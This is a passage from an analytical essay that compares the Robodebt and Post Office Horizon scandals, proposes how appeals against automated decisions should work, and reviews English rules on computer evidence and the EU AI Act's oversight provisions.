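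In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet did not include this advice. From March 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to the level of the tribunal that published its decisions. It accepted each ruling for the person concerned and continued averaging for everyone else.

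The same thing nearly happened in court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the judges little to decide. Deanna Amato's case followed, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

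Horizon contained bugs, whereas the Robodebt calculation worked as officials had designed it. Better testing could have found Horizon's Dalmellington fault but would have passed Robodebt's averaging formula. Both institutions, however, presumed that the figure was right, made the other side disprove it, collected in the meantime, and settled or defeated each challenge separately. Even with a correct formula, those habits would have left people defenceless against the next mistake, such as an employer recorded under two names.

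### What a working appeal needs

An appeal can be designed to reflect each of these habits, starting with access to the log. For a disputed day, the person should be able to see every entry, who or what made it, the software version, and the known faults in that version. With such a log, someone with little expertise could have spotted four identical deliveries of £8,000 at one branch. For a Robodebt recipient, the most useful line would have been "we calculated this income by dividing an annual total by 26". Harder cases need an expert, and the institution should pay for one because it chose the system.

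Sometimes an appeal has to be decided after the log has been lost. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* describes a process for operators with incomplete records. They still have to show that a Horizon shortfall probably occurred, but under the guidance they may need less evidence than usual. Without such an allowance, an institution could defeat a claim by losing the records, and would have little reason to keep them.

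Second, an appeal needs a reviewer who can change the result and has evidence from outside the machine. A reviewer who only rereads the same screen will tend to confirm the machine's result, like the person who approved a Patriot engagement based on the system's own classification. In a Post Office branch, outside evidence might be the courier's receipt for the cash. The reviewer should also be independent of the body that made the claim. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* sets out Williams's recommendation of a standing public body to run redress schemes whenever public bodies have wronged people.

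People also have to be able to afford to appeal. Suppose a claimant has a 40 per cent chance of gaining £20,000 and a 60 per cent chance of losing £15,000. The appeal loses £1,000 on average, so a cautious person with a good case may not appeal. If the award can't go down, the same appeal gains £8,000 on average. The new appeal for operators who accepted a fixed sum of £75,000 can't reduce what they already have. They also get free legal advice and need only write a short explanation. These terms will attract some weak appeals, which the state has to pay to review.

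The third part is to suspend recovery and punishment until the review is over. Let p be the probability that the debt is false, H the harm of collecting a false debt, and D the cost of delaying a true one. Suspension is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

For the bill of 6,435 dollars, a three-month delay costs about 64 dollars in interest at 4 per cent a year. If the delay also adds a 2 per cent risk that the debtor never pays, D is about 193 dollars. If wrongful collection costs the person 1,000 dollars in loans and late fees, suspension is better whenever p exceeds 16 per cent. For a prosecution, H is so much larger that a small doubt should be enough to justify suspension. The Post Office could have used daily cash counts to guard against a dishonest branch operator who went on stealing during the review, and the counts would also have produced independent evidence.

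Suspension protects people only if the review ends. The Justice Gap reports that fixed-sum offers to Horizon claimants took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30, and that full assessments took 450 days.

The fourth part is a search for similar cases. One register should record the amount, transaction type and software version for every dispute. When a reviewer upholds a complaint, the institution should look for the same fault in other people's records, including those of people who never complained. Some affected people won't come forward even when invited. The Justice Gap mentions 174 people who had not answered letters asking about convictions that the government might be able to quash. A claimants' lawyer attributes their silence to trauma, fear and mistrust. Settling one case should not stop this search, or the institution can repeat what the department did with Masterton's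 debt.

The search should extend to older systems. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, accounting software that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the operators, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that campaigners had pieced together how Capture worked from people who came forward, because the Post Office said it had no information. He also said that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government has since announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

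None of this needs to be expensive. If each of the 300 false shortfalls took three days to investigate, the work would take about four people full time. Investigating an equal number of real losses would raise that to about eight people, who would still cost very little compared with £100 million in legal costs.

### Computer evidence in English courts

For someone facing prosecution, the trial is the last chance to challenge the machine. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required a party relying on a computer record to show that no misuse of the computer had affected the record. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the output.

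Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, it takes little evidence to rebut the presumption, and the party relying on the record must then prove that it is sound. But that evidence is usually in the error logs, which the other side holds. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how a person could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it. A rule that requires the defendant to show a fault first would address her concern only if it also gave the defendant access to the logs.

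Ministers urge caution, arguing that computers now produce so much of the evidence in criminal cases that proving each one reliable would clog the courts. They also argue that the Horizon convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported this second argument when the Ministry of Justice opened its consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

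The second argument has some force, because Fujitsu staff stated that Horizon was working properly, and similar statements might well have satisfied section 69. Restoring the old section, as Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in February 2026, could therefore lead to routine certificates with little scrutiny. Her revised amendment, in Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, was better. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Only evidence in real dispute would have needed proof, which also answers much of the worry about volume.

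She withdrew that amendment on 10 March, after ministers indicated that they preferred to act through court rules. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 in May. Lord Arbuthnot noted that the minister's letter to him described stricter practice abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory process for authentication.

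The rules on computer evidence have not yet changed. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) listed a discussion of computer evidence under Part 20, which governs hearsay. But the committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, does not amend Part 20. A defendant in October 2026 therefore still faces the presumption, and her lawyers should ask early and specifically for error logs, software versions and records of remote access.

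### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

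These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a claimant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

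The Act covers about half of what the four parts of an appeal require. It requires logs but does not entitle the affected person to see them, and keeping them for six months is far too short if an agency can reopen payments from years earlier. It requires an overseer who can reverse an output, but not an independent reviewer who hears the person's case. These articles do not suspend recovery during a dispute or require an agency to look for other victims of the same fault.

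The Act might not have covered either scandal. Its definition of AI depends on a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as dividing an annual income by 26 or adding up a till. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not make this distinction. Since 2018 its Article 22 has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, however simple the software. Where it allows them under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. But an agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each decision, so a claimant's protection may depend on whether that official really examined the case.
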